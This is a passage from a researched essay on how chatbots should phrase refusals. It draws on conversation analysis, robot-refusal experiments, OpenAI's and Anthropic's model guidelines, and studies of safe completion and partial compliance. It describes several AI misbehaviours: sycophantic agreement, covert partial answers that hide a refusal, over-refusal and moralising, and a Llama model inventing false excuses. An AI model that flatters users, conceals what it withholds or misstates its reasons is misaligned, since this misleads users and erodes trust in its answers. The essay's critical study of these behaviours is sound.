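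Chatbot designers can borrow only some of this, because their users have usually made a request in writing. *Arriving at no* (2021), which drew on 68 recorded visits by adults, found that few patients demand or request antibiotics outright. A doctor who rules them out is often refusing something that nobody asked for, and could simply recommend the cough medicine. If a chatbot only offers something else, people notice that it hasn't answered the request. Designers would therefore do better to copy the doctors who gave both kinds of advice, by saying no and suggesting a specific next step.

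### From recordings to dialogue patterns

Robert Moore, a sociologist at IBM trained in conversation analysis, has tried to make findings like these usable for chatbot builders. In TechTarget's *Conversational UX design*, he says that conversation analysts write for other social scientists and are not concerned with building technology, so somebody has to translate their findings. His translation is the Natural Conversation Framework, which *The IBM natural conversation framework* (Moore, An and Ren, 2023) presents as a new way to design conversational systems. The framework contains about a hundred reusable patterns. Its basic unit is an expandable sequence, an adjacency pair with places where either party can add a question, ask for a repeat or drop the matter.

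In the pattern called Sequence Abort, a user drops a request before getting an answer, for instance by typing "never mind". The system stops working on the request and gives a brief reply, called the abort acknowledgment. One of Moore and colleagues' systems chose this reply at random from a list that included "Suit yourself!", "Whatever you say" and "If you say so." They advise designers who find these replies inappropriate to use "Okay" instead or omit the acknowledgment.

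The pattern determines what kind of turn should come next, but the designer chooses the words, and that choice matters for refusals. Suppose a chatbot asks the man with the blank form who is going to read the note, and he types "never mind" before it can refuse. Replying "Okay" lets the subject drop, while "Suit yourself!" makes him sound unreasonable for withdrawing.

A refusal pattern could work in the same way, with slots for sympathy, a next step, the refusal itself and the reason. A fixed list of phrases would fill these slots badly, because human speakers tailor what they say to the listener, which conversation analysts call recipient design. A language model can tailor its wording more easily than a fixed list can. For a modern chatbot, the pattern would be most useful as an instruction to the model or a checklist for judging its replies.

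### Robots that say no

Roboticists were studying how a machine should refuse before chatbots were widely used. In *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues argue that refusing is an ordinary part of working together, and illustrate this by rewriting an Isaac Asimov story. In the original, two engineers on Mercury send a robot to fetch selenium from a dangerous place, and it circles the deposit, caught between obeying the order and protecting itself. In the rewritten version, the robot says it can't go and mentions the volcanic activity, which gives the engineer the information he needs to correct the plan and order it to look somewhere else.

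Briggs and colleagues list five conditions that a robot should check before it accepts an instruction:

1. It knows how to do the task.
2. It is physically able to do it.
3. It can do it now, given its other goals.
4. Its role obliges it to do it.
5. Doing it would not break a norm.

Each condition gives a different reason for refusing. A robot that checks only the first three might fetch a builder "one more plank" by ripping it off the neighbour's fence. A chatbot that receives the doctor's-note request knows how to write the note, is able to, has nothing more pressing to do, and has a role that includes writing documents. The request therefore meets every condition except the last, so an honest reason for refusing has to come from that one.

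Experiments suggest that people take a machine's objections seriously. Participants told a small humanoid robot to knock down towers of soda cans, including a red one they had just watched it finish building. The robot protested when they chose the red tower, showed signs of distress if they insisted, and obeyed after three repeated requests. When other towers were still standing, nearly everyone responded to the protest by choosing a different one. Between a third and a half of participants ended the task while the robot was still refusing. Its objections had a similar effect when it did not look human and when it communicated in text, which makes the finding more relevant to chatbots. Some participants may have felt sympathy and others may just have found arguing with a robot pointless, but the refusal changed what they did in either case.

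### Matching the refusal to the request

Considerate people vary their tone when they refuse requests. Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019), in *Tact in Noncompliance*, tested whether people expect a robot to do the same. Drawing on the concept of face, they predicted that the best refusal would threaten the user's face in proportion to how wrong the request was.

In one study, 58 Americans watched videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot, teaching two students the game Battleship. One student leaves the room to take a call, and the other asks Pepper either for a hint about how to win or to check whether there is any money in the absent student's wallet. Pepper answers with a pointed question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?") or a rebuke ("You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!"). Each participant saw all four combinations of request and response.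 They rated how likeable the robot was and rated its harshness on a scale from "not enough" to "too much".

| Request | Pepper's reply | Harshness | Likeability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hint | Question | About right | No clear change |
| A hint | Rebuke | Much too harsh | Fell |
| Look in the wallet | Question | Not harsh enough | No clear change |
| Look in the wallet | Rebuke | About right | No clear change |

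The pattern fits the prediction, but the evidence is uneven. Jackson and colleagues report Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis accounts for the data than another. The factor was almost 89,000 for the rebuke being too harsh a response to the hint, but below 3, which is weak, for the other three harshness results. Participants also found the question too polite as an answer to the wallet request, though they had thought Pepper too polite from the start. Since only excessive harshness made the robot less likeable, Jackson and colleagues suggest erring on the gentle side. Chatbots currently tend to err on the harsh side, given how often Li and colleagues found them calling a request wrong.

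Besides seriousness, Briggs and colleagues would have a robot consider whether the person knew the request was improper, and how sure the robot is that it was. If it isn't sure, it should soften the refusal or ask a question first. They distinguish between "I would be a bad robot if I did that" and "You're a bad person for asking me to do that", which blame different parties. They doubted that language models could manage such distinctions, and advised against using models like GPT-3 in morally sensitive settings because nothing in them explicitly represented how a listener would take a phrase. Developers used language models anyway, and now try to get the tone right through training.

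When a request is improper, asking a question first can give the wrong impression of what the machine is willing to do. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020) gives the example of a person who tells a robot to punch "the student". The robot asks whether the person means Alice or Bob, and when told Alice, says that punching Alice is forbidden. The question implied that the robot was willing to punch somebody, and the refusal leaves open whether it would punch Bob. Similarly, a chatbot that asks the man which illness the note should mention suggests that it is willing to write the note. Asking whether he was really ill would be safer, because the answer could change what the chatbot ought to do.

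### The reply to the man with the form

Together, these findings suggest a reply like this: "Needing a note for one day off is a nuisance. You could ask your manager to count the day as unpaid leave, and I can draft that message now. I can't write the doctor's note, because it has to come from a doctor who has seen you."

The chatbot opens with sympathy but doesn't claim any feelings. The next step it suggests is specific, like the cough medicine, and it offers to start on it at once. It says no explicitly. Its reason is a no-fault account, since it describes how doctors' notes work and doesn't comment on the man's honesty. The reason is also true, unlike many polite excuses. The chatbot leaves out the friend's "I'd love to" because a chatbot shouldn't say that.

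If the man wanted fifty notes to sell to his colleagues, the wallet result would favour telling him plainly that this is fraud. For one missed day, he would probably find a rebuke too harsh. The case for putting the alternative first is unsettled. Stivers saw parents accept a plan most readily when the positive advice came first, but in the 2006 count, ruling out antibiotics prompted questions whether it came before or after that advice. A designer who prefers to open with the refusal would still be following most of the advice here.

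### The objection from equality

Critics can reply that these norms suit people who are roughly equal and will meet again. Ann has to be careful with Bella because she may want to have coffee with her next week. The man with the form may close the window and never think of the chatbot again, and the chatbot loses nothing if he does. On this account, Ann's padding helps maintain a relationship, and a chatbot has no reason to copy it because it has no relationship to maintain.

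Supporters of the view can answer that everyday talk is the wrong comparison. Conversation analysts also study institutional talk, where people talk to get a particular task done, as in a surgery or on a call to the police. Doctor and patient are not equals, and a patient may never see an out-of-hours doctor again. The doctor in the recording still expressed sympathy, gave a reason and suggested something to do. These parts evidently have a use beyond maintaining a friendship. The antibiotic studies indicate that people are more likely to go along with a refusal if they leave with a way to deal with their problem. *Qualitative interview study of parents' perspectives, concerns and experiences* adds that an explanation of why antibiotics were unnecessary usually made a visit more acceptable to parents who had not openly asked for them.

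The answer is good, but it narrows the view. Doctors don't say they would love to prescribe, and their reasons concern the illness, not their own plans. A chatbot modelled on them would keep the reason and the next step but drop most of the personal warmth and hesitation in Ann's refusal.

The comparison with doctors also has a weak point. Parent and doctor both want the child to get better, and the doctor refuses because the drug wouldn't work. The forged note might work, but the man and the chatbot disagree about whether he should have it, and more information about doctors' notes won't change that. The wallet experiment involves a request that is wrong and not merely useless, but its participants saw the student and the robot almost as peers, a kind of relationship the critics say a chatbot lacks. Better evidence would come from recordings of professionals refusing improper requests from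 strangers, such as a surgery receptionist asked to backdate a sick note.

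## The case for saying no plainly

Supporters of plain refusals want chatbots to make clear at once that they are declining, keep the refusal short, and leave out apologies and moralizing. A surgery receptionist who won't backdate a sick note can refuse much like this, telling the caller in one sentence and then taking the next call.

Their reply to the man with the blank form might be: "I can't write a fake doctor's note. I can help with a message to your manager about the day off." The no comes first, and the only reason the chatbot gives is the word "fake". Compared with the reply built from the most common features of current refusals, this one drops the warning that he could lose his job. It also offers "a message" where the other offered "an honest message", because "honest" hints that he was about to lie. (He was, but he knows that.)

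A plain refusal should specify what is being refused. GPT-4o's stock refusal, "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request", is short, but it opens with an apology and leaves this out. A user who had asked for three things in one message would not know which one had caused the refusal.

### Why the no should come first

People who ask for something need to know whether they will get it, so they can look elsewhere if not. When Marcia turned Donny down without saying no, he understood her because both of them knew how such calls go. If a chatbot replied, "Absence rules can be stressful, and it often helps to talk to your manager," the man would not know whether it had refused. He might think it had misread his message and ask again.

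Pomerantz and Heritage's principle, that people minimize stated rejections where they can, works because the other person can take a hint and withdraw the request. A chatbot user has already sent the request and can't easily take it back halfway through the reply, so a chatbot that followed the principle would refuse just as often, but less openly.

An explicit no also makes mistaken refusals easier to catch. A journalist working under an authoritarian censor might read a page of sympathy, the kind of deflection that Pattison and colleagues recorded, without noticing that the chatbot had turned her down. If the chatbot refuses in its first line, she can object, explain herself or use a different tool.

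In the antibiotic studies, ruling antibiotics out prompted more questions from parents. That is limited evidence against a plain refusal here, because patients seldom ask for antibiotics outright, whereas the man has explicitly asked for the note. A plain refusal can also include the specific next step that those studies support.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Both companies publish documents on how their models should behave, and both documents lean towards plainness. In the October 27, 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) asks the model to explain briefly why it can't answer in full and then give as much safe help as it can. OpenAI added this approach, called safe completion, to the Spec in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. When a user states an illicit purpose outright, the model should simply refuse, in words such as "Sorry, I can't help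 with" followed by the thing requested. In every case the reply "should never be preachy".

OpenAI illustrates the tone with pairs of replies, one acceptable and one not. When a user asks for a graphic sex scene, the acceptable reply begins "Sorry, I can't write explicit sexual content" before offering a milder version. "Sorry, I won't engage with content like that" is unacceptable because it might come across as judgemental. Both sentences are short and include an apology, but the second uses "won't" instead of "can't" and refers to "content like that" without naming it, as if the request were too distasteful to repeat.

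In another pair, a user asks for racist jokes. The acceptable reply explains that the model doesn't write content that insults people over race or ethnicity. The unacceptable reply tells the user that "It's important to treat everyone with kindness." A workable test for separating a reason from a sermon is whether the sentence describes what the model does or tells the user how to behave. By this test, "That would be forgery" is a reason, while "honesty is important in the workplace" is a sermon.

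In a third example, a user wants help making a competitor look bad. The unacceptable reply declines to spread "negative or false information", which casts suspicion on the user, who never mentioned anything false. OpenAI's preferred reply offers to write about the strengths of the user's own product. A chatbot usually knows very little about the person it is refusing, so any comment on their motives is partly a guess.

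OpenAI allows apologies but says that "just once per context is appropriate". It groups extra apologies with needless hedging, disclaimers and reminders that the user is talking to an AI, all of which it says slow people down and can seem condescending. The distinction is subtle, since OpenAI lists "unfortunately I can't" among the phrases a model should avoid, yet several of its own example refusals open with "Sorry".

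All of this is a guideline, the weakest kind of instruction in the Spec, so the context of a conversation can override it. For example, a firm that builds a bereavement service on OpenAI's models could ask for gentler refusals.

OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since. The version of August 18, 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the version of October 29, 2026, which rests on five values: serving people's intentions, limiting harm, being honest and transparent, supporting people's ability to act for themselves, and care. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that this update also removed most of the rules on style. The examples from 2025 therefore show what OpenAI considered a good refusal at the time, and may not apply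 to its newer models.

Two of the new values in OpenAI's Model Spec could favour different ways of refusing. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that honesty and transparency include being truthful about what the model does, which favours an explicit no. Care includes following relevant social norms, and people normally soften a refusal or avoid stating it. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old in practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have overdetermined answers, so they teach little about difficult cases.

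The racist jokes have the same weakness, because hardly anyone would expect a model to write them. The doctor's note is a better test. The man has stated an illicit purpose, which calls for a simple refusal under the 2025 wording. But he also has an ordinary problem, explaining a day's absence to his employer, and safe completion would have the model help with that.

Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026 for its general-access models. Under the passage on declining, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Claude should say openly when it isn't helping or is holding back some of its help, but it need not give reasons if it thinks withholding them is prudent. Anthropic calls this being a "transparent conscientious objector".

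OpenAI and Anthropic agree that a model should not disguise a refusal, but they differ on whether it should explain one. OpenAI's 2025 wording asks for a brief reason in most cases, while Anthropic leaves the decision to Claude. They also treat conscience differently. OpenAI labels as unacceptable an example reply about racist jokes that begins "I can't in good conscience", while Anthropic wants Claude to refuse as a conscientious objector would. An objector refuses openly and on principle, but can do so without lecturing anyone.

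The models' behavior in early 2026 loosely fits that difference. In the refusals that Li and colleagues collected, Claude Opus 4.6 called the request wrong more often than GPT-5.3 did, though their study does not link this difference to the documents. GPT-5.3 still called the request wrong in most of its refusals. That is a high rate for a model whose developer says it should never preach, even though a model can call a request harmful without preaching. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 Spec that its production models did not yet fully follow it.

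### Whether a chatbot can apologize

By early 2026 the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models had almost stopped apologizing when they refused. *Chatbot apologies*, by Magnus, Buccella and D’Cruz, offers a philosophical reason to welcome this change. It argues that a chatbot can produce the words of an apology but cannot actually apologize.

Magnus and colleagues start from the philosopher Nick Smith's account of the categorical apology, the weightiest kind. Smith lists twelve features, including that the person apologizing admits the facts, accepts responsibility, names the principle they broke, promises not to do it again, and feels sorrow or guilt. Magnus and colleagues call the other extreme a rote apology, such as the recording that apologizes for the delay while a bank keeps a caller on hold, and they put chatbots at that end. When a user told Microsoft's Copilot that one of its wrong answers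 had cost him $130, it replied that it was "really sorry to hear that" and understood how frustrating this could be. Those words could express sympathy if a person said them, but they don't express anything Copilot feels.

Smith treats his list as an ideal, so something that falls short of it may still be an apology. Magnus and colleagues therefore add two arguments, the first about language. An apology is a performative utterance, meaning that saying it does something, as an umpire's call does. It also depends on the speaker's attitude to their own conduct, and Magnus and colleagues argue that a chatbot writes "I" only because people so often wrote "I" in its training text.

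Their second argument is moral. Apologies repair relationships between parties who can hold each other to account. A chatbot can't intend to do better, even if a later version makes fewer mistakes, and many chatbots lose the conversation once the user closes the window.

Magnus and colleagues argue that users gain little by pretending that a chatbot is sorry, because they learn only about the pretended chatbot. They are replying to the philosopher Fintan Mallory, who has defended a similar pretence for factual statements. Mallory argues that people go along with the fiction that a chatbot is asserting things because it helps them learn about the world, much as someone can use Orion's belt to find a star without believing in Orion. Magnus and colleagues allow for one exception, a future system whose apologies would at least carry information because it apologized more for graver mistakes and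 not at all when it had made none.

This is a persuasive account of apologies for mistakes, although anyone who thinks that language models have beliefs and intentions will reject some of the premises. (Magnus and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers disagree about this.) It is less persuasive about the "sorry" in a refusal. When the employee in CARLA's dialogue tells the boss "I'm sorry" and "I have plans", the employee isn't confessing to anything or promising to stay late next time. Most of Smith's twelve features don't apply, because nobody has done wrong. The employee is acknowledging that the boss will be disappointed, and little more. Magnus and colleagues accept that rote apologies may have some value as "rituals of politeness". If the bank's recording deceives nobody, "Sorry, I can't write that" probably doesn't either. "I'm so sorry to let you down" is harder to defend, because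 it implies a feeling and a relationship.

An example from Magnus and colleagues shows when an apology is appropriate. In November 2024 a user asked a Llama 3.1 model for links to its sources. The model responded that it couldn't provide them and apologized "for any inconvenience this may cause". When asked why, it cited copyright and the risk of seeming to endorse a source, then repeated the apology. After the user objected that these excuses made no sense, the model withdrew them, explained that its training data contained no web addresses, and apologized for the confusion. They regard this last apology as better than the first two because it acknowledges what went wrong in the exchange. It was also warranted because the invented reasons had misled the user, whereas refusing the links had wronged nobody.

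The better argument for cutting "sorry" from a refusal is that it does little. At the start of a reply it signals that a refusal is coming, but the refusal follows two words later anyway. If a model apologizes in every refusal, users can't tell from the apology how serious the matter is. When the request is improper, the apology also muddles the message, as it did in the refusals Zappavigna analysed. These problems are small, so a company that keeps a single "sorry" is not making much of a mistake.

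Users may still like apologies. Magnus and colleagues cite research by Zahra Ashktorab and others, some of it their own, in which users preferred chatbot apologies that included an explanation and some empathy. They also cite a 2010 study by Min Kyung Lee and others, which found that people judged a robot more competent and likeable if it apologized. But these apologies followed errors, which give users a grievance that justified refusals do not. In Lee's study, people with a more practical attitude to the service responded better to compensation than to an apology, and the closest equivalent to compensation in a refusal is an offer of something else.

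### Agreement that stops too early

In its message about the lost $130, Copilot apologized even though the user's complaint opened the conversation and Copilot had no earlier answer available to check. Magnus and colleagues observe that chatbots tend to apologize whenever a user expresses a grievance, whether or not it has any basis. Apologizing this way is a small case of sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse.

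The plain view's most serious argument against copying people is that it could make models sycophantic. When the speakers Pomerantz studied disagree, they often say "yeah" to keep things friendly, then state the disagreement after a "but". If a developer trains a model on people's ratings of its replies, and the raters enjoy agreement more than correction, training will strengthen the friendly opening and weaken the disagreement that should follow. The resulting model would open tactfully but never get to the disagreement.

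The opening also affects the rest of the reply, because a language model writes each word based on the words before it. A reply that begins "One day off really shouldn't need a doctor's signature" already agrees with the man, which makes the forged note a more natural continuation than it would be after "I can't". Even if the model then refuses, he has heard that his grievance is justified, and he may remember that better than the refusal.

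In Pattison's study, models often considered the case for a request and still declined, although we can't tell from a count of refusals how often conceding a point leads a model to comply. The models in Li's study seldom expressed appreciation or agreement when they refused. For plainly harmful requests, then, the risk that a concession leads to compliance is mostly a reason not to add human-style agreement in future.

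Saying no plainly matters more when users want approval. Before asking for the note, the man might describe his employer's rule and ask whether he would be justified in getting round it. No safety policy tells the model to refuse that question, and the tactful answer starts by agreeing with him. Myra Cheng and colleagues, who built a test of such behaviour called ELEPHANT, define "social sycophancy" as preserving a user's face to excess. Their definition uses the politeness theorists' concept of face to describe a fault. Some padding to protect face is polite, but too much of it makes the advice worse.

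A rule against agreeing too much would not be enough, because the flattering response is sometimes a disagreement. Pomerantz's bridge player got a flattering disagreement from her friend, who had presumably seen her play. OpenAI's 2025 Spec contains almost the same case. A user says they are still bad at drawing faces, and OpenAI labels a reply that begins "I bet you're better than you think" overly optimistic and unhelpful. The acceptable reply agrees that faces are hard and suggests exercises, such as drawing only eyes for a few sessions. OpenAI has good reason to reject the response that conversation analysts would call preferred, because the model has never seen the drawings.

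### What happens when an AI disagrees

All of this assumes that frank disagreement helps the user. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* (2026) describes a University of Michigan experiment that gives some reason to doubt it. Atakan Atamer and colleagues asked 482 US adults to consider one of three dilemmas: a conflict between a partner and family, whether to forgive a partner who had cheated, or whether to voice a preference that a group of friends didn't share. None had an objectively right answer. Participants made a choice and rated how strongly they believed in it. They then read an AI response that either agreed with their reasoning or challenged it, and the team measured their confidence and their opinion of the AI.

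Participants grew more confident when the AI agreed with them, but their confidence did not fall significantly when it challenged them. Those it challenged were more likely to see the AI as "machine-like" and less able to understand emotions, and they were less interested in using AI for similar conversations. Atamer suggests that people who hear an AI disagree "may simply discount the AI's response".

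The first result supports the plain view because it means that agreement, including a chatbot's polite "yeah", has an effect even when the user has already decided. The second result is weaker counter-evidence than it looks. People facing a dilemma with no right answer have little reason to lose confidence when a machine takes the other side, and they might respond differently to being told that a plan is illegal or a fact is wrong. The experiment also compared agreement with disagreement without testing blunt disagreement against tactful disagreement, so it can't show whether a "yeah, but" would have changed more minds than a "no". That comparison would help decide between this view and the previous one.

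A refusal also has less to achieve than advice does. It works if the chatbot doesn't write the forged note, even if the man isn't persuaded that forging one is wrong.

Supporters of plain refusals can accept that the AI seems more like a machine, because it is a machine. Magnus and colleagues want designers to keep users clear about what they are dealing with, and a reply that makes an AI seem less human might even help. Users' loss of interest in coming back is harder to dismiss. A company that depends on repeat visits has a commercial reason to prefer the agreeable reply, whatever its published guidance. The man will probably also have other questions about his job, including some that he badly needs answered honestly. If one plain no puts him off, he may take them to a chatbot that tells him what he wants to hear.

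## The case for giving partial help

Most requests have several parts, and often only one is a problem. The man with the blank form wants a forged note, which a chatbot shouldn't supply. He also wants to explain a missed day and find out what his employer will accept, and a chatbot can help with both. Supporters of partial help want the chatbot to find the parts it can help with and address them in the same reply, so that it refuses as little as possible. The technical term is partial compliance, which means giving some of what the user asked for and withholding the rest, either openly or silently.

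The best argument for partial help is that a chatbot usually can't tell why somebody is asking. A question about how thieves steal cars might come from a thief, a crime novelist or a person who has just bought a car. If the chatbot can only answer fully or refuse, it has to guess, and a wrong guess either gives a thief detailed instructions or gives the car owner no help. A broad overview of the common methods is useful to the owner and gives a thief little new information. To write it, the chatbot has to judge what its answer would make possible, which is easier than judging a stranger's motives.

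The two previous views are about how to word a refusal. Partial help reduces how much the AI refuses, and a designer could combine it with either kind of wording.

### From judging the request to judging the answer

For years developers trained chatbots to answer safe requests in full and refuse unsafe ones outright. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) gave a bare "I can't help with that" as the ideal reply to a request for shoplifting tips.

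In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how easily this approach goes wrong. They gave o3, a model OpenAI had trained to refuse, two requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. One read like an engineering exercise, and o3 supplied figures and a list of components. The other began "Tell me how to light", and o3 replied only that it was sorry and couldn't help. A full answer to either request would have been equally dangerous, but the wording had changed o3's estimate of the user's intent.

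Their alternative, safe completion, scores what the model writes instead of whether it correctly refused. The training has two stages. In the first, OpenAI attaches the relevant safety policy to a prompt and has a model reason about the policy before answering. Another model weeds out the unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the chatbot on the remaining reasoning and answers, but removes the policy from the prompt, so that the chatbot learns to apply the policy without seeing it. An earlier OpenAI method, deliberative alignment, worked in the same way but told the model to choose between complying and refusing. Safe completion gives it three options:

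- Answer directly, if the request is harmless.
- Give general guidance without operational detail, if the policy restricts the subject but doesn't rule it out.
- Decline politely, with a short reason and alternatives, if it can't safely meet even part of the request.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. Each answer gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

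*r = h × s*

A seriously unsafe answer scores 0 for safety and gets no reward, however helpful it is, while a minor breach only reduces the reward. An answer that is safe but useless also gets very little. This is the main change from refusal training, which rewards a bare "I can't help with that" whenever refusing is correct. An answer can be helpful directly, by doing the task, or indirectly, by serving the user's underlying goals through good alternatives and a clear explanation of the refusal. A high score on either kind of helpfulness is enough.

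Some invented numbers for the doctor's note show the effect. A convincing forgery might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. A refusal with a finished message to the manager might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6, so training would push the model towards that reply.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing, which used to depend on whether the user seemed to be seeking advice or instructions for it. The policy now depends on whether the answer would make the harm materially easier to commit, for example by giving step-by-step guidance or troubleshooting. A model may now describe well-known methods of car theft in broad terms. But intent still matters when the user states it. If someone says they want to blow up a building, the model should courteously refuse, even if they then ask only for general information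 that the policy would otherwise allow.

### How well safe completion worked

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, which they had trained to differ only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI had trained with safe completion. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the first comparison is better evidence about safe completion. About 9,000 prompts came from real ChatGPT traffic on sensitive subjects, and a reasoning model graded the answers.

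In the controlled comparison, safe completion made answers safer when the user's intent was unclear and left safety about the same otherwise, apart from a small decline on malicious requests about wrongdoing. Among safe answers, helpfulness rose slightly for harmless and ambiguous requests and by more than a point on a 1-to-4 scale for malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones.

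The jump in helpfulness on malicious requests is less impressive than it sounds. The grading scale gives a bare refusal 1, the lowest score, general safety advice 2, and a concrete alternative 3. A model that stops issuing bare refusals will therefore score higher almost automatically, whether or not the alternative is useful to the person who asked.

Human ratings avoid some of this problem. Three to five reviewers compared the answers to each of 2,000 requests, all about illicit behaviour. They didn't know which model wrote each answer and didn't see OpenAI's policy. In the controlled comparison, they found the safe-completion answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained answer more helpful 30% of the time. They rated 90% of the safe-completion answers as safe, compared with 87% of the others, so the extra help did not reduce safety.

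Mistakes also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. This is the expected result if the method works, because a model that has learned to leave out operational detail will probably leave out some of it even when it misjudges a request.

Safe completion soon became OpenAI's standard approach. When OpenAI added it to the Model Spec, the company said it should make responses near safety limits "more helpful and transparent". OpenAI has since retired both models it compared, removing GPT-5 Thinking from ChatGPT in February 2026 and o3 in August.

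Other researchers have tried to get such replies without retraining a model, by adjusting its internal activations as it writes. A 2025 method called SafeSteer pushes the activations towards safe content in place of a refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the refusal and steers the rest of the reply towards explanations and constructive alternatives. When safe content replaces the refusal, the user may not realise that the model declined the request.

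### Five replies, rated by users

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared partial compliance with other kinds of reply. In the study, 480 people in the United States each rated eight exchanges with a chatbot. Each exchange consisted of a neutral-looking request, a motive the participant had to imagine having, and a reply GPT-4o had written in advance. One request was for classic jokes. The benign motive was to compile a coffee-table book as a humorist, and the malicious one was to find jokes that could be turned against particular groups.

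The replies came in five types:

| Type | What the reply does | How participants reacted |
|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | Declines without elaboration | Worst |
| Explanation | Declines and gives a reason | In between, and slightly better than redirection |
| Redirection | Declines the specifics and offers related information | In between |
| Partial compliance | Gives general information without mentioning that anything is missing | Less than half the negative effect of direct refusal |
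| Full compliance | Answers completely | Best |

Participants rated each reply on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, transparency and frustration. Ratings depended most on whether the reply matched what the participant expected, and the imagined motive made almost no difference overall. But refusals bothered participants who imagined a malicious motive more than those who imagined a benign one. Zheng and colleagues conclude that developers should focus more on writing thoughtful refusals than on detecting intent, although they add that detecting intent accurately would still be valuable.

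Participants preferred full compliance even when their motive was malicious. Ratings like these can therefore help a designer choose how to withhold something, but not whether to withhold it. The motives were also imaginary, so someone pretending to want offensive jokes loses nothing when a chatbot refuses to tell them. Zheng and colleagues also couldn't check that participants stayed in character.

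Zheng and colleagues then tested nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 45 requests of their own and 440 from an existing test set. The models used partial compliance less often than the other kinds of refusal. Reward models, which score candidate answers during training, may be part of the reason. The team tested five of them, along with GPT-4o acting as a judge, and found that they often ranked partial compliance last among the refusals. When the motive was malicious, several ranked direct refusal first.

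All nine models are old. OpenAI retired three of them (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini) from ChatGPT in February 2026, and all three predate safe completion. Partial compliance was also rare in Li's later study, which included newer models but used only plainly harmful prompts.

### What the participants may not have noticed

Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance more narrowly than most people would, as a reply that "appears cooperative" but is "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", with no statement of refusal. They say it creates an illusion of compliance. Participants may therefore have liked it because they didn't realize the chatbot was withholding anything.

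Participants also rated partial compliance as more transparent than direct refusal, even though this kind of partial compliance hides the refusal that a direct reply states openly. Some participants may have fairly marked the direct refusal down for giving no reason. Still, a designer who used these ratings to find the most open reply would pick one that conceals a refusal.

Participants also rated each reply immediately and never had to use it. A real user who relied on a vague answer might discover only later that it was not enough. This makes the reward models' low scores for partial compliance look more reasonable, since reward models should give lower scores to vague, incomplete answers.

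It is unclear how much of the advantage would remain if the reply admitted the omission. Redirection is the closest the study comes to announced partial help, and participants liked it less than partial compliance. But the sample redirection only offers to suggest resources, while partial compliance supplies information at once. Participants may have disliked the admission, or getting an offer instead of an answer. A better experiment would show people the same partial answer with and without a sentence about what is missing.

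Yuan's results are more encouraging for announced help. Their reviewers preferred the safe-completion models. In the sample reply to a request for the pyrotechnic details, GPT-5 first listed what it wouldn't provide and said why. It then pointed to safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers. The list of omissions gave away nothing new because everything in it came from the user's request. Other chatbots could also describe what they are leaving out in the user's own words.

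### Answers that change the question

People also give partial answers without saying so. In *Transformative answers*, Stivers and Hayashi (2010) studied replies to yes/no questions in recordings of everyday English and Japanese. In one recording, a woman asks her housemate whether he has ever eaten steak tartare, and he says, "I tried it once." He confirms a smaller claim than the one she asked about. In another, a man asks whether Boston is close to New York and hears that it is about four hours by car. This reply changes the question from closeness to driving time.

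Such replies made up 12% of the answers in the English sample and 7% in the Japanese one. In ordinary conversation, the person who asked rarely objects. Stivers and Hayashi explain that these replies leave a possible disagreement unspoken, so the conversation can continue. This seems to support silent partial help, since a chatbot that gave a vaguer answer than the user wanted would be following a common human practice.

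The resemblance is weaker than it looks, because the change is easy to see in the human answers. "Tried" is weaker than "eaten", and the man who asked about Boston can decide whether four hours is close. A chatbot user who gets a vague answer can't compare it with the full answer, because they haven't seen the full one. The recordings also concern questions, not requests, and a changed response to a request is often easier to notice. For example, everyone at the table would have noticed if Alex had passed the salt instead of the pepper.

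Politicians' answers are a closer match. *Answers and evasions* (Clayman, 2001) draws on more than 100 broadcast news interviews. In one, an interviewer asks John Deutch, then the US deputy secretary of defense, about reports that American troops were exposed to chemical weapons in the Gulf War. Deutch says there was no "widespread" use. Asked whether there was any use at all, he denies any "offensive" use by Iraqi troops. Asked about accidental exposure, he returns to "widespread". A viewer who missed the adjectives would have heard flat denials.

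Clayman distinguishes open from covert resistance to a question. A speaker who openly sidesteps a question draws attention to the evasion, but can limit the damage by giving a reason or asking the interviewer's permission to move on. Covert resistance may go unnoticed, but if someone notices it, the speaker looks devious as well as evasive. The speaker also can't soften a covert evasion in advance without revealing it.

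News interviewers try to catch evasions. One listened to a long reply from a spokesman for the presidential candidate Ross Perot, then told him, "You never answered my question." Chatbot users have no interviewer to catch evasions for them, so partial help given without saying so is likely to go unnoticed more often than it would on television. But a popular chatbot answers so many requests that users will sometimes notice. Once they learn that it sometimes gives vague answers on purpose, they have reason to distrust its general answers on every subject, even those that are as complete as it can make them.

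### What company rules say about withheld help

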